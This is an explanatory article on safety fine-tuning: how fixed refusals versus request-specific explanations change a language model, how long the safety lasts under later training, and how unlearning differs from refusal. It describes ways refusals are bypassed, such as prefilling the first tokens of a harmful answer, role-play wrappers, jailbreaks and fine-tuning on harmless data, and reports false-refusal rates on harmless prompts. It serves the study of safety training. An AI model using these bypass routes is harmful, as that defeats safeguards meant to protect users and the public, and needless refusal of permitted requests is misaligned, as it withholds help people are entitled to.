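# How the Wording of Refusals Affects What Safety Fine-Tuning Changes in a Language Model

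## What safety fine-tuning trains, and what it could change

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers collect such requests, pair each one with the reply they want, and train the model further on the pairs. The reply is often a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that".

Safety fine-tuning comes late in a model's development. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) divides the process into three stages. Developers first pretrain the model on enormous amounts of text, then tune it on instructions with suitable responses, and finally adjust it using pairs of responses that people have ranked. They can add safety examples at either of the later stages, and few are needed. A 2025 draft of the textbook describes work by Bianchi and colleagues in which adding 500 safety examples to a large set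 of ordinary instructions substantially reduced the harmfulness of a model's answers.

For comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 15 trillion words and word pieces. A model learns a good deal of dangerous information from that much text, and 500 short replies probably could not remove it.

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Most English words are a single token. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores, which gives probabilities that add up to one. In a toy example with a vocabulary of four words, the network reads "So long and thanks for" and scores "all" at 1.2, "the" at 0.9, "your" at 0.1 and "that" at −0.5.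 Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A model answers questions by the same operation. If it is given the question "What is the founding year of the World Health Organization?" and the date appeared often enough in its training text, it will assign most of the probability to "1948". In this sense, the model can be said to know the fact.

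Supervised fine-tuning works on these same probabilities. Each training example consists of a prompt *x* and a target text *y*, the response the model should give to that prompt. For every token of the target, the training program takes the probability that the model currently assigns to it, given the prompt and the earlier target tokens, and computes the negative logarithm. Added up over the target and averaged over the dataset, these numbers make the cross-entropy loss, which *Retracing the Past* (2025) writes as

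$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

Here θ is the model's weights and *D* is the dataset. A target token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and an improbable one adds a lot. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. This makes the target more probable and, because probabilities must add up to one, makes other continuations of the same prompt less probable. Pretraining uses the same loss on different data.

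The formula contains only the prompt, the target and the weights. It has no term for why a request is dangerous or what the model would otherwise have answered. Training can therefore succeed through any change to the weights that makes the target text more probable, whether or not that change affects the model's knowledge.

Long texts accumulate more loss than short ones, so researchers who want to compare texts use the average loss per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

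$$\text{perplexity}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right)$$

Suppose the reply "I can't say" is three tokens, and before training the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The three losses are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, so the average is about 1.535 and the perplexity is about 4.6. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the average loss falls to 0.11 and the perplexity to 1.1. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) interprets perplexity as the number of real choices the model has at each token (strictly, the geometric mean of those numbers). Perplexity is 1 when prediction is perfect and equals the vocabulary size when the model guesses uniformly at random.

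Perplexity can also describe a target text before the model is trained on it. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) scores safety responses by their perplexity under the original model. A high score means the model would have been very unlikely to produce the response without safety training.

### Three things that training can change

Suppose developers fine-tune the model that has learned the date 1948 to answer "I can't say" whenever someone asks about the founding of the World Health Organization (WHO), and the training loss falls close to zero. At least three different changes in the model could produce this result.

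Training may have changed only the words the model produces. In that case, prompts that resemble the training prompts now trigger a stock reply, and the rest of the network runs much as before. Training may instead have made a deeper change, to how the network gets from a request to a decision or an answer. The network would then represent the question as one to decline, and this representation would steer the output. A third possibility is that training removed the stored knowledge, so the weights no longer link the WHO to 1948.

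There is no sharp line between changing the wording of a refusal and changing the internal process that leads to it, since even a stock reply needs something inside the network to trigger it. Triggers differ in how much of the request's meaning they depend on.

Some evidence suggests that safety training can change how a model routes unsafe inputs while changing little else. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small models on an artificial language in which every input combined an operation with the things to perform it on. This imitates the way "design" is harmless next to "cycle" and harmful next to "bomb". They then fine-tuned the models to return a single empty token for unsafe inputs. The weights of the feed-forward layers changed only slightly, but in a specialised way that pushed unsafe inputs into directions that those weights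 multiply to zero. Safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters in the models' activations, and the researchers found similar clusters in Meta's Llama chat models. Inputs built to evade the training produced activations close to those of safe inputs, and the models processed them as safe. The training therefore seems to have put a gate in front of an ability that the models still had. The researchers chose the empty token to imitate the low variety of real refusals, so the experiment cannot show whether more varied target text would have produced a different gate.

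*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) also gives a theoretical argument for separating a model's words from its knowledge. It splits a model into a final output stage and the network that feeds it, and derives two bounds. The amount of information about a fact that shows in the output can come very close to zero if the output stage becomes insensitive to the fact. The amount left in the hidden representations depends only on the rest of the network, and stays above zero whatever the output stage does. A model can therefore stop stating a fact that remains intact in its hidden representations. The bounds don't show that the fact survives any particular kind of training, because fine-tuning usually adjusts the rest of the network as well.

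How could anyone tell the three changes apart from outside? Researchers mainly use three tests. They rephrase the question; they train a probe, a small model that tries to read the answer from the larger model's internal activations; or they retrain the model briefly and see what comes back. For the WHO example the predictions differ:

| What training changed | Rephrased question | Probe | Brief retraining |
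|---|---|---|---|
| Only the words | "1948" comes back once the wording is far enough from the training prompts | Finds 1948 | Practice at answering other date questions brings 1948 back |
| The internal route | Ordinary rephrasings still meet "I can't say"; unusual ones may slip past | Usually finds 1948, and perhaps a signal that separates declined questions from answered ones | 1948 comes back once retraining has undone the new route |
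| The stored knowledge | The model guesses, however the question runs | Does no better than chance | Other dates do not help; the model has to learn 1948 afresh |

The tests are less conclusive than the table makes them look. A failed rephrasing proves little, because nobody can try every wording. A failed probe is also weaker evidence than it seems, because probes read activations, and a fact can be stored in the weights without showing up there. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point to models where probes fail to get high accuracy but jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's training) still extract the answers.

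Retraining has the opposite weakness, because it may teach the model the fact again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by using facts that nobody could infer from one another. They split the supposedly forgotten facts at random, retrain the model on one part, and test it on the other. If the model answers "1948" again after retraining on unrelated dates, the date must still have been in its weights.

The paper uses the WHO's founding year as its example because someone with a rough sense of history could guess that the organisation dates from the mid-twentieth century, but not whether the year was 1948 or 1949. This allows a strict definition of removal, based on comparing the actual model with one from a world where the right answer was 1949. If unlearning really removes the information, then after both models go through the same procedure, their weights should not differ in any predictable way.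 In information-theoretic terms, the weights and the answer have zero mutual information.

### Declining a request and removing knowledge

Whether surviving knowledge counts as a failure depends on what the training was for. Safety training aims to make the model decline a request, which doesn't require removing any knowledge. If a model answers "I can't say" to every question about the WHO while its weights still encode the founding year, 1948, the safety training has succeeded. The same result would be a failure for unlearning, which is training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a model and keep the rest.

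Researchers do not agree on how to define the second aim. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of specified training data, which succeeds if the model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. They class refusal of harmful requests as a separate objective, defined by a policy rather than a dataset. If one web page that gives the WHO's founding year is deleted, a model retrained without it will still answer "1948", because thousands of other pages give the date. Yoon and colleagues' definition treats that as the correct result. For dangerous knowledge it would be useless, which is why safety researchers such as Deeb and Roger ask whether the information itself is gone.

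Both camps are wary of judging by outputs alone. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares unlearned models with models retrained without the data, and finds that an unlearned model can appear to have forgotten the data while its internal representations remain far from those of a retrained model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) grades unlearning by depth, from suppressed behaviour to weakened representations to full removal, and places most gradient-based methods at the shallowest level.

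If the risk is that users will obtain certain content, a model that reliably withholds it has dealt with the risk, even if it keeps the underlying knowledge. Yoon and colleagues accept that this is often sufficient. Keeping the knowledge can even serve safety, since a model that knows nothing about a hazard can hardly explain why it is dangerous. But refusals can fail. A jailbreak can get past them, and if developers publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, someone can train the refusals away. Users could then obtain the knowledge that remains, which is why Deeb and Roger regard removing it as a stronger assurance than refusal.

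### The training signals

Unlearning methods start with a forget set, which is text whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, which is text whose content it should keep. In the running example, the forget set would contain questions and passages about the WHO's founding year, and the retain set might contain other facts about the organisation along with general text. Deciding what the model should forget and what it should keep takes judgement. For example, Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

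Most methods then minimise a combined loss. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, write it as

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\big[L_f(x,y;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}\big[L_r(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

where $D_F$ is the forget set and $D_R$ the retain set. The retain loss $L_r$ is typically the ordinary cross-entropy from above, or a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. The number λ sets how heavily keeping counts against forgetting. Too low, and the model loses general ability along with the target; too high, and it forgets very little. Deeb and Roger report their main results at settings that cost a model no more than 5% of its original accuracy on the retain set.

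Safety fine-tuning data often mixes refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to harmless ones. Without the helpful answers, a model could lower its loss by refusing everything.

The forget loss $L_f$ is where the methods part ways. For "I don't know" training, Yoon and colleagues give a formula that is simply cross-entropy on a prewritten reply. It is the same formula that trains a fixed refusal, with other words in the target. The difference in aim between safety training and this kind of unlearning leaves no trace in the mathematics, and that alone is a reason to ask whether the two produce different changes in the model. The signals to compare are these:

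- Fixed refusal: one stock sentence serves as the target text for many different harmful requests.
- Varied refusals and request-specific responses: the target changes in wording, or in content, for example by explaining what is dangerous about the request.
- "I don't know" training: the target is a profession of ignorance about the forget set.
- Gradient ascent: there is no target text, and training raises the loss on the unwanted text to make it less probable.
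- Negative preference optimization (NPO): a form of gradient ascent whose push weakens as the unwanted text becomes less likely than it was under the original model.

Some experiments also use representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which disturbs the model's internal activations on forget-set text. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out that RMU and gradient ascent both push the model away from its old answer without defining a new one, and the output tends towards random tokens.

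## Fixed refusals are learned much like arbitrary sentences

Cross-entropy training only makes the target text more probable, so a model could learn to refuse without using the meaning of the refusal, just as it could learn to answer every harmful request with a remark about the weather. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then measured how well different kinds of safe replies persist through further training.

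To measure how alike refusals are, they first gave two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions from BeaverTails, a public dataset. They then counted how often each five-word opening appeared. The most common opening appeared in about 1% of replies to harmless instructions and more than 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama's replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". Replies to harmful instructions also scored much higher on self-BLEU, a measure of how many words and short phrases each reply shares with the others.

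The data that developers use for safety training is repetitive too. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20.5% of the two-word sequences in the replies of a general instruction dataset were distinct, compared with 15.2%, 10.3% and 4.8% for three safety datasets. Such replies contain few ways of refusing for a model to learn.

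Zhang and colleagues call a safety behaviour an "outlier mode" if the replies to harmful prompts are nearly the same whatever the prompt, and are also much less probable under the original model than replies to harmless prompts. They write the probability condition as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{harm}}}\big[\text{perplexity}_\theta(r \mid x)\big] \;\gg\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{benign}}}\big[\text{perplexity}_\theta(r \mid x)\big]$$

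where *r* is the reply to prompt *x* and θ is the weights of the original pretrained model. The definition puts no number on "much less probable". For sameness the researchers use a self-BLEU of 0.5 as the dividing line, because it cleanly separated refusals from ordinary answers in every model they studied.

The perplexity of a refusal depends on which model computes it. Liu and colleagues found an apparently opposite result, that safety replies had lower average perplexity than general ones. But they used models from the Tulu 3 family, and a model already trained on stock refusals will assign them low perplexity. The outlier definition requires a model from before safety training. Even those models sometimes refuse, as Kissane and colleagues found in 2024. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and claim only that a stock refusal is an unlikely reply to the particular harmful prompts they consider.

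### Fitting a refusal and fitting an unrelated sentence

If a refusal is just another string to the model, the model should learn it about as fast as it learns an unrelated one. To check this, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a mixture of harmful and harmless instructions and varied the target text for the harmful ones. One version used a fixed refusal, another a fluent sentence unrelated to the request, and a third request-specific responses. They tracked ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the target's wording reappears in the same order in the model's reply.

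Both fixed sentences reached almost perfect scores within about 100 training steps, both on harmful prompts from the training data and on harmful prompts the model had never seen. Scores for the request-specific responses stayed much lower.

That last result is less interesting than it looks, because there are countless good ways to explain why a request is dangerous and ROUGE-L only measures overlap with the wording of one of them. A model could write excellent explanations for new prompts and still score badly. The comparison between the two fixed sentences is more informative. If the model had learned the refusal by connecting it to some existing idea of declining, it might have learned it faster than the irrelevant sentence. It was not obviously faster, although both sentences were so easy to learn that a small difference would have been hard to see.

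### Why improbable text produces large updates

Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly each kind of target text would change the model's weights. They computed the gradient for each kind of target from the same model state and the same four harmful prompts, without updating the weights. A gradient gives the direction in which training would change the weights, and its norm indicates the size of that change. They looked only at the output head, the final layer, which turns the network's last activations into a score for every token.

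| Target text | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability per token | Gradient norm | Cosine with fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 846 | 0.12% | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed string | 7.09 | 1,200 | 0.08% | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed explanatory refusal | 4.30 | 74 | 1.4% | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Request-specific response | 1.23 | 3.4 | 29% | 7.34 | −0.05 |

The perplexities and probabilities here assume that the losses are averages per token, which they almost certainly are. If 1.23 were the total loss for a whole response, the model would have had an implausibly high 29% chance of producing an explanation dozens of words long, word for word.

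The arithmetic of softmax explains part of the difference in gradient norms. The output head holds a vector of weights $w_j$ for each token *j* in the vocabulary, and the token's score is the product of that vector with the last activations *h*. For a target token *y*, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \big(p_j - \mathbb{1}[j = y]\big)\,h$$

where $p_j$ is the current probability of token *j*, and the indicator equals 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. The push on the target token is therefore proportional to one minus its probability. In the example from the World Health Organization question, the three tokens of "I can't say" started with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, so the pushes have sizes of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Once training has raised each probability to 0.9, they shrink to 0.1. An improbable sentence gets an almost full-strength push on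 every token, and the same step pushes down whatever the model had expected to write.

This can't fully explain why the fixed refusal's gradient is eight times as large as that of the request-specific responses, because the push on a target token never exceeds 1. A token with a probability of 0.12% gets a push of 0.999, and one with a probability of 29% still gets 0.71. Two other differences probably contribute. Many tokens in a fluent explanation are almost certain given the words before them, so they add almost nothing to the gradient. The other tokens push in different directions and partly cancel when averaged over a long response, whereas a short fixed sentence repeats the same few pushes for all four prompts.

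Some of the eightfold gap is due to the length of the responses rather than to whether they suit the request. *LESS* (2024), which describes a method for choosing training data, reports that longer responses have smaller gradient norms. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) finds the same for solutions to maths problems, with the norm falling roughly as 1/log *T* for a response of *T* tokens. If a refusal has 10 tokens and an explanation has 150, that rule would make the refusal's gradient about 2.2 times as large from length alone. This is only a rough guide, since the maths solutions were mostly far longer than 10 tokens.

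A cosine of 1 means that two gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The output head has hundreds of millions of weights, and two random directions in a space that large would have a cosine very close to 0, so the 0.30 between the fixed refusal and the arbitrary string is a real overlap, though a modest one. Some of it may arise because both strings displace the same expected words.

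The measurement also covers only four prompts and one layer. It describes what training must do to make the model produce certain words. Changes in how the rest of the network evaluates a request would barely show up in the output head.

### What the model still has to recognise

A fixed refusal is constant only across *harmful* requests. To produce it for new harmful prompts while still answering the harmless instructions in the training mixture, the model has to detect something that separates the two groups. The same is true when the fixed reply is an unrelated sentence. The model may well have memorised the words of the reply, but it can't have memorised when to use them, because it had never seen the new prompts.

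Zhang and colleagues tested this recognition in trained versions of Llama-3-8B using XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound risky, such as "How can I smash my exam next week?" The model trained on fixed refusals declined 76.0% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the harmless ones. A model trained on request-specific responses declined 75.5% and 9.6%. The grader's verdicts vary by about one percentage point between runs, so the two models were about equally good at distinguishing unsafe prompts from harmless ones, although they differed in what they wrote in response.

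Stock refusals can still make a model refuse harmless prompts if the training data contains enough of them. When Liu and colleagues raised the share of safety examples in the training data of a model with 1 billion weights from 0% to 40%, its false refusal rate on XSTest rose from 63% to 84%. A model trained without safety examples shouldn't refuse most harmless prompts, so the 63% probably includes other failures as well.

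The ability to recognise harmful requests may come mostly from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to tell 300 harmful prompts from 300 harmless ones, using the model's activations just before it began to reply. The probes were about 99.7% accurate on the original Llama-3-8B and equally accurate on the versions trained with fixed refusals and with request-specific responses. However, the harmful prompts all came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, so the probes could have learned to tell the datasets apart by style. The result therefore doesn't prove that the model represents harm as such.

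Other work makes it plausible that a model trained to produce a meaningless output can still recognize harmful content. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model to produce it whenever harmful content was about to appear. The token had no prior meaning, yet the model could then be used to classify harmful text. The empty token in Jain and colleagues' experiments worked similarly.

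In larger models, recognising harm and writing a refusal appear to use different parts of the network's activations. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, the direction that encodes harmfulness is nearly perpendicular to the one tied to refusal, with a cosine of 0.16. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual model in which harmful and harmless requests are easiest to tell apart at layer 9, while the change that accompanies a refusal keeps growing until at least layer 18. The cosine between that model's harmfulness and refusal directions stayed between −0.10 and 0.10.

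If recognition comes first and the words come later, training on a fixed refusal only has to link a new string to a distinction the network already makes. That would explain why 100 steps are enough and why an irrelevant sentence works just as well. It also raises the question of how strong the link is.

### How long each kind of reply lasts

Zhang and colleagues trained models to be safe, trained them again on harmless data, and checked how much of the safe behavior remained. They compared stock refusals with targets from their own method, Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST).

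A NEST target is a response that a chat model writes to a specific request after being told to analyse how and why the request is harmful and to respond appropriately. Chat models tend to give stock refusals even with this instruction, so the researchers first weakened the model's tendency to refuse. For the Llama chat model, this step cut the share of targets that opened with a stock refusal from 94% to 0.2% and raised the average length from 36 to 117 words.

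The safety stage used 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, and only the target text for the harmful ones differed between conditions. The second stage used 10,000 harmless instructions. After each stage, the models answered 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, and a language model graded every answer from 1 (safest) to 5. The harmful rate is the share of answers that scored 3 or more. A middle condition used the chat models' ordinary replies to harmful requests as targets.

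| Model | Target text | Harmful rate after safety stage | After harmless stage | Rise in points | Share of safety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 49.26% | 74.83% | 25.57 | 50% |
| | Chat model's replies | 46.51% | 63.77% | 17.26 | 68% |
| | NEST | 28.83% | 58.73% | 29.90 | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | Stock refusals | 23.87% | 86.50% | 62.63 | 18% |
| | Chat model's replies | 18.34% | 73.20% | 54.86 | 33% |
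| | NEST | 10.54% | 70.10% | 59.56 | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock refusals | 41.86% | 79.83% | 37.97 | 35% |
| | Chat model's replies | 37.74% | 68.70% | 30.96 | 50% |
| | NEST | 35.07% | 60.61% | 25.54 | 61% |

NEST had the lowest harmful rate on all three models, both before and after the harmless stage. Measured by how much that rate rose, though, its safety did not last better on every model. The rate rose least on Llama-3-8B but most on Qwen2.5-7B, by 29.90 points against 25.57 for stock refusals. On Mistral-7B it rose slightly less than with stock refusals and slightly more than with the chat model's replies.

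Comparing rises is slightly unfair to NEST because a model that starts out safer has more room to get worse. The last column corrects for this by dividing the share of safe answers after the harmless stage by the share before it. NEST scores higher than stock refusals on this measure for every model, although the chat model's ordinary replies score highest on Qwen2.5-7B. Safety did not last with any kind of target, since training on 10,000 harmless examples still left a model that gave harmful answers to most of the requests.

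The researchers drew the stock refusals at random from a list that they credit to *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning. The strings in that benchmark are professions of ignorance, such as "I'm not certain about that" and "I'm drawing a blank on that one". If the researchers used the list unchanged, their baseline trained models to answer harmful requests by claiming not to know the answer. That reply doesn't fit a request for help writing a threatening letter, and an ordinary apology might have lasted longer. The middle condition supports this possibility, because its targets for Qwen and Llama were probably mostly ordinary refusals, and both models kept more of their safety than they did with the stock strings.

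A second retention test gives a clearer result. Zhang and colleagues further trained the Llama-3-8B versions built with fixed refusals and with NEST on 7,473 school maths problems. The fixed-refusal model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 60.6% to 16.2%, and the NEST model's fell from 67.7% to 34.2%. Although the two models started only seven points apart, the NEST model kept about half of its refusals and the fixed-refusal model about a quarter.

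With NEST targets, harmfulness rose as the researchers increased the harmless data from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. It rose fastest somewhere in the middle of that range, then levelled off. A larger share of safety examples in the first stage improved retention but made the models worse at ordinary instructions.

### Do explanations leak what refusals withhold?

A long explanation of why a request is dangerous could contain some of the dangerous content, or it could mislead the grader just by sounding responsible. Zhang and colleagues checked for both problems on Llama-3-8B before any further training.

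Longer refusals don't seem to have received better scores from the grader. Among answers that counted as refusals, the NEST model's averaged 71 words and the fixed-refusal model's averaged 17, but both had a mean harmfulness score of 1.09. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, rated 35.6% of the NEST model's answers unsafe, compared with 44.6% for the fixed-refusal model and 92.5% for the untrained one.

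When the grader looks for details that someone could act on, NEST's advantage depends on how specific the harmful content has to be. With a moderate threshold, 20.8% of the NEST model's answers qualified, compared with 23.5% of the fixed-refusal model's. With a stricter threshold, which picks out the level of detail that would worry a safety team most, NEST lost its advantage, with 5.2% of its answers qualifying compared with 4.0% of the fixed-refusal model's. That is about 27 answers against 21, out of 520 each, which is too small a difference to show that NEST is worse.

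No answer that the grader classed as a refusal reached even the moderate threshold. The leaks came from requests that the models complied with. The researchers point out that an explanation can alert someone to a hazard they hadn't known about, which these measures may miss.

### The same idea with preference training

Zhang and colleagues also tested NEST in preference training, the later stage that uses ranked pairs of responses. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model to favour one response in each pair over the other.

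Here the researchers sampled 50 responses to each prompt from the model itself. One scoring model rated each response's helpfulness *r*, and another rated its harmfulness *c*, with negative values for safe responses. They chose the safe response with the lowest product *r* × *c* as the preferred one. Suppose a helpful explanation has *r* = 2 and *c* = −3, and a curt refusal has *r* = 0.2 and *c* = −4. The products are −6 and −0.8, so they would choose the explanation even though the refusal is a little safer. The rejected response was usually the most harmful candidate.

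The baseline used the preference pairs that came with the dataset. After DPO and then 10,000 harmless examples, the harmful rates were:

| Model | Baseline: after DPO, then after harmless stage | Rise | NEST: after DPO, then after harmless stage | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.06%, then 75.40% | 75.34 | 0.19%, then 71.28% | 71.09 |
| Alpaca | 66.32%, then 86.79% | 20.47 | 58.05%, then 84.35% | 26.30 |
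| Vicuna | 7.56%, then 48.53% | 40.97 | 3.53%, then 45.83% | 42.30 |

NEST ended lower on all three models, but only by 2 to 4 points, and Mistral was the only model on which it rose less. Both Mistral versions refused almost perfectly after DPO, then lost most of that safety when trained on harmless data. A near-perfect score straight after safety training is therefore a poor guide to how long the behaviour will last.

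The comparison also mixes several differences. The baseline's responses came from an Alpaca model, so Mistral and Vicuna learned from another model's text in the baseline but from their own in NEST. NEST also dropped every prompt for which none of the 50 responses was safe enough, which removed 34% of the prompts for Alpaca. However, NEST's models gave less harmful answers than the baseline when the researchers forced replies to begin agreeably or wrapped the requests in role-play.

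### How well perplexity predicts retention

Zhang and colleagues think that NEST targets last longer because they are closer to what the original model would have written. They propose predicting retention from a target's perplexity under the original model, which takes little compute to measure.

In the gradient comparison, the figure of 846 for the fixed refusal is the perplexity of the target text before training. To measure retention, the researchers instead had the fine-tuned model answer harmful prompts and computed the perplexity of its answers under the original model. On Llama-3-8B, the perplexity was 38.38 for stock refusals and 3.58 for NEST. It was 30.00 and 2.78 on Mistral-7B, and 5.43 and 2.52 on Qwen2.5-7B.

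Within each model, higher perplexity went with a larger rise in harmfulness (correlations of 0.49 to 0.67). When the researchers pooled all the models and variants, the correlation fell to 0.28, which means perplexity accounted for only about 8% of the variation. Lowering perplexity below about 3 brought no proportional benefit.

Scoring the model's own answers can also mislead. A model that complies with harmful requests writes fluent text, which has a low perplexity, and it has little safety left to lose. For example, one variant of stock-refusal training on Llama-3-8B had a harmful rate of 77.37% after the safety stage, and the rate rose by less than 5 points afterwards. Its perplexity was 3.59, almost the same as for NEST. In the correlation, this variant appears to support a link between low perplexity and a small loss of safety, although the model was never safe.

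A smaller DPO experiment avoids this because it varied the perplexity of responses that were all safe. The researchers used one pool of candidates from Alpaca and changed only the rule for choosing the preferred response. Choosing the safe response with the lowest perplexity led to a harmful rate of 14.81% after DPO and 58.63% after the harmless stage. Choosing a random safe response led to rates of 11.92% and 60.95%, and choosing the one with the highest perplexity led to 12.88% and 65.82%. The order after the harmless stage matches the theory's prediction, even though the low-perplexity rule had the highest harmful rate after DPO. However, the final rates span only about 7 points, and the paper gives no error bars. The rates after DPO are also far below the 58% that NEST reached on Alpaca in the main DPO experiment, so these results can be compared only with one another.

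Research outside safety supports the general principle. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained an instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B further on chemistry text and measured how much it forgot of 50,000 examples from its instruction training. Forgetting rose steadily with the pretrained model's loss on each example. Among examples the instruction-tuned model had learned equally well, the chemistry training caused roughly a quarter as much forgetting of those familiar to the pretrained model as of unfamiliar ones.

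They also tested this causally on smaller models by mixing some of the later training data into pretraining. Models with this early exposure did about as well as those without it after the second stage of training, but forgot less in the third. Their explanation, based on a simplified linear network, is that early exposure lets a model store a skill in features that later data does not activate, so those features receive no gradient and do not change. However, the experiments used text about music and general instructions, and they made the model more familiar with the data instead of choosing more familiar data for the model. Applying the idea to refusals is reasonable, but still an extrapolation.

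Training on improbable targets may also weaken a model's other abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) reports that training on higher-perplexity text is associated with larger drops in performance on tasks the training did not cover. This is consistent with improbable text causing larger changes to the weights, but it does not show how long the trained behaviour itself lasts.

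NEST targets are more probable than stock refusals, but they are also specific to the request and longer, so the same 1,000 examples contain many times more safety text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not separate the effects of probability, specificity and length. A long explanation with the same wording for every request would have helped separate length from specificity. They included one in the gradient comparison but not in the retention experiment.

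Average loss per token is also a poor guide to how likely the model is to *start* a reply. At the losses in the gradient comparison, a 10-token refusal has a probability of about 10⁻²⁹, and a 150-token explanation has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁰. The exact explanation is far less likely than the exact refusal, despite its much lower perplexity. But a vast number of similar explanations exist, and once one is under way, each word makes the next easier to predict. The average can therefore be low even when the original model would hardly ever have written the opening.

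## Why the opening words of a refusal absorb most of the training

A safety-trained model differs from its original version mainly in how it begins a reply to a harmful request. After the first few words, the two models predict much the same text. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. If they are right, a model can pass ordinary safety tests after learning little more than a new way to start these replies.

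### How far into a reply the training reaches

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models behind them. They took 330 harmful requests from a safety benchmark, HEx-PHI, and paired each with a harmful answer from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At every position in those answers, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

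$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here *P* is the chat model's prediction, *Q* is the base model's, and *v* runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero where the models agree. If the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 and "Step" 0.05, and the base model gives the reverse, the divergence is 2.65.

The chat model diverged from the base model far more over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

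The researchers also made the base models, which had no safety training, begin their replies with the opening of a refusal. The table shows how often the finished replies were harmful:

| Opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
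| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they have declined, and a model learns this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words likely. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the benchmark with such openings ("I cannot" or "I apologize"), and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

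Conversely, when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and when given 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%. Without these tokens, its harmful rate was close to zero.

### Why the later words teach so little

Much of this follows from the gradient on a target token's score, which, as before, is the token's probability minus one. The following probabilities are illustrative, not measured. They show what a base model might assign to each token of a stock refusal, given the tokens before it:

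| Token | Probability before training | Gradient on its score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm | 0.01 | −0.99 | 4.61 |
| sorry | 0.10 | −0.90 | 2.30 |
| , | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.36 |
| but | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.51 |
| I | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.11 |
| can't | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| help | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.29 |
| with | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| that | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.11 |

The first two tokens of the refusal account for 81% of the loss and 57% of the total push. After "I'm sorry, but I", the model already predicts the rest of the sentence well, so there is little for training to change.

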